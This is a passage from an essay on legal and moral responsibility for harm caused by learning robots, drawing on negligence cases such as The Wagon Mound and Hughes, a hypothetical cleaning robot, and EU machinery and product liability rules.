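The most direct reply to Matthias is that manufacturers decide whether to sell a robot that learns, even if they may be unable to control what it then learns. Mudry, Degallier and Billard report this reply in *On the influence of symbols and myths in the responsibility ascription problem*. It comes from the philosophers Marino and Tamburrini, who point out that a robot's creators chose to make it independent and chose the limits of its independence. They compare the creators to parents, who can be liable for what a young child does even though they don't control each movement, and add that courts have routinely dealt with such cases.

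Matthias partly concedes this. In another footnote, he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It looks like the main point, since selling the lifts is the decision the manufacturer controls most.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that armies should not use unpredictable robots in war, because nobody could be held responsible for what the robots did. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), replies that a society might accept the risk collectively, as it does with road traffic. When someone dies in a crash, people rarely blame whoever set the speed limit. One weakness of this comparison is that the people most at risk from a war robot usually get nothing from it, while most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from roads.

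Organisations that use AI often know that it may surprise them. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* quotes a UK Ministry of Defence document that lists the risk of AI systems behaving unpredictably, "particularly in new or complex environments". After publishing this warning, the ministry could not reasonably claim that nobody had foreseen such behaviour.

But such a general warning gives little guidance about what to prevent. If it made the ministry blameworthy for anything that later went wrong, foreseeability would no longer limit blame. The House of Lords had a similar worry in the tea urn case, where Lord Thankerton said that the lower court's approach would turn the manageress into "something like an insurer". Someone who uses an unpredictable machine should be responsible for investigating and limiting the harms it might do, but not for every harm as if she had chosen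 it.

### Sharing responsibility

Matthias finds no single person with enough control, but several people may each have had some. Mudry and his colleagues, all roboticists, think the creator and the user should share responsibility as they do for any other machine. The creator is responsible for the possibilities the robot offers, and the user for what he does with them. In the candle case, the programmer is responsible for how hard the robot pushes, the seller for the instructions about naked flames, and the owner for leaving a lit candle on the floor and going out.

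Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and drive on. He owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". A person has it if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they took every precaution.

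If the lorry drives itself, many people may meet that condition, including the software engineers, the testers, the officials who checked it against the standards, and its users. Kiener thinks the practical difficulty is dealing with so many people.

This is a convincing account of who owes an explanation, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who was mostly asking who deserves blame or has to pay. Kiener accepts that someone who is answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. And where hundreds of people wrote millions of lines of code, as Hellström notes, it may be hard to blame any one of them.

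People may also blame the machine. In a 1995 experiment that Hellström describes, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. He expects this tendency to grow as robots become more capable, and many researchers worry that it will let people escape responsibility.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

English negligence law already has a rule for harm that is foreseeable in general but not in detail. It comes from an appeal about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf, caught fire and did extensive damage. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water.

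This would not have mattered under *Polemis*, an English decision of 1921. A dock worker had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court held the careless party responsible for all the direct consequences, foreseeable or not.

The Privy Council, a London court that heard final appeals from much of the Commonwealth, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound*. The judges held that a careless person is liable only for harm "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". They also rejected judgement by hindsight, writing that "After the event even a fool is wise." The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, a direct result of the spill, but liability for that damage would not have created liability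 for the fire.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered a case in which the kind of harm was foreseeable but the way it happened was not. One evening in Edinburgh, Post Office workers went for tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten came to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The flame shot up about 30 feet, and the younger boy suffered severe burns.

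Experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords allowed it because a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, as this boy did. Lord Reid said the cause was "a known source of danger" which had "behaved in an unpredictable way". It made no difference that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

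*Hughes* was a Scottish case and *The Wagon Mound* an Australian one, but English courts follow both. The rule closely matches the argument that people can foresee kinds of harm without foreseeing individual events.

The weak point of asking whether a kind of harm was foreseeable is that someone has to decide how broadly to describe the kind. In *Doughty v Turner* (1963, archived on BAILII), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid at an English factory. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal relied on *The Wagon Mound* and rejected his claim because people could have foreseen a splash but not a chemical eruption. But a splash of hot liquid would also have burned him, and it is hard to see why an eruption differs in kind from a splash if an explosion does not differ in kind from a fire.

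The House of Lords preferred a broad description of the risk in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000). A council had left a rotten boat on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought that younger children might foreseeably fall through the wood, but that nobody could have foreseen older boys trying to restore the boat. The Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, which covered the accident.

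A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. The owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case, *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, and won. The first case had found the fire unforeseeable, but the evidence in the second showed that a ship's engineer should have known the oil could catch fire in rare circumstances. Since there was no good reason to let the oil escape, even a small risk was enough for liability.

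### How the rule would apply to a cleaning robot

Suppose the cleaning robot circles a table leg and its brush catches the fringe of a tablecloth. With each lap the robot pulls the cloth a little further, until a candle slides off and sets fire to the curtains. Nobody would have predicted this sequence, but the programmer should have foreseen that the robot might pull or knock over something that was burning, so under *Hughes* the unusual way the fire started would not protect her from liability.

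She would not automatically be liable, because she might have taken reasonable care. If she had fitted a brush that stops when it catches on something and warned owners about candles, a court might decide she had done enough. Lord Macmillan said that the care the law requires "varies directly with the risk involved", so a court would expect less of her if the worst likely result were a bruised foot.

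Suppose that the brush's rubbing releases a poisonous gas from a new floor varnish, and that no chemist knew this could happen. Like the Sydney fire, the poisoning would be a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The brush may also have scratched the floor, which the programmer should have expected, but liability for the scratches would not make her liable for the poisoning.

The number of robots in use also affects what programmers can be expected to foresee. If the chance of a candle fire is one in 100,000 per home each year, an owner might reasonably never think about it. A company with robots in 500,000 homes should expect about five such fires a year, so it can't treat them as freak events.

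Makers also have to foresee what people will do. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went straight through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. They did not need to show that the car had done something nobody could explain. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put one third of the responsibility on Tesla and two thirds on the driver, and Tesla said it would appeal.

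### Stricter tests for emergent behaviour

A programmer who can't work out what a controller will do by studying it has more reason to test it. In the article that introduced the rubbish-collecting robot, Ronald and Sipper proposed that a product using any technology with emergent behaviour "should trigger a stringent review of the testing process" before anyone approves it for production. They thought that conventional products need only minimal testing because engineers understand the theory behind them and know the limits within which it works, whereas emergent methods have no such known limits.

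Ronald and Sipper distinguish systems that are hard to design from those that may misbehave after sale. An evolutionary search for ways to pack goods may take an unpredictable time, but anyone can check the finished arrangement. A program that shares work between web servers may run perfectly until heavy traffic makes its performance collapse. The review is for products that may misbehave after sale. They mention handwriting recognition on Apple's Newton, a pocket computer, whose mistakes became a joke in a national comic strip. They also mention anti-lock brakes, where a failure could kill someone and lead to an expensive lawsuit.

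The proposal is sensible, but its criterion for requiring a long review is unreliable. It defines behaviour as emergent only if it surprises an observer who knows the design, so a company that wants to avoid the review has an incentive to report no surprise. It would be better to ask whether anyone can derive the product's behaviour from its design, and to require the derivation. Minimal testing also seems too little for some conventional products. The F-22's computers failed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, although nobody had evolved or trained their software.

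### European rules on machines that go on learning

The European Union has put some of these ideas into law. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that keep learning in use.

Manufacturers of such machines must assess how the machines may behave after they go on sale. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that this assessment mainly concerns the space in which a machine will move and the tasks it will perform. Manufacturers must also record the decisions that safety software makes, which should help investigators later establish what happened.

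The Regulation requires the assessment to cover hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, from the way its makers intend its behaviour to develop. A manufacturer has to consider what a robot could do within its permitted space and tasks, but does not have to list everything it might learn.

If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people in a robot's path, the manufacturer can't approve its own work. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists self-evolving safety components among six categories that an outside body must assess. This assessment resembles Ronald and Sipper's review, but it is required because of the technology, whether or not anyone finds the behaviour surprising.

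A further change came into force on 27 July 2026. Machines with AI safety components had been due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's general AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* now requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. How much manufacturers will have to do depends on a text the Commission has not yet adopted.

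The cleaning robot may be exempt from all of this. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists household appliances for domestic use among the exclusions, because other product safety laws cover them. A similar robot built to clean warehouses would probably fall under the Regulation.

A home robot's maker can still be liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The Directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should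 remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

This closes much of Matthias's gap for compensation, because the injured person no longer needs to find someone who had control. Foreseeability still matters in one defence, which member states may remove. Manufacturers can avoid liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder to prove than a lack of negligence, because the defence fails if the knowledge needed to find the defect already existed, even if a competent engineer would have missed it.
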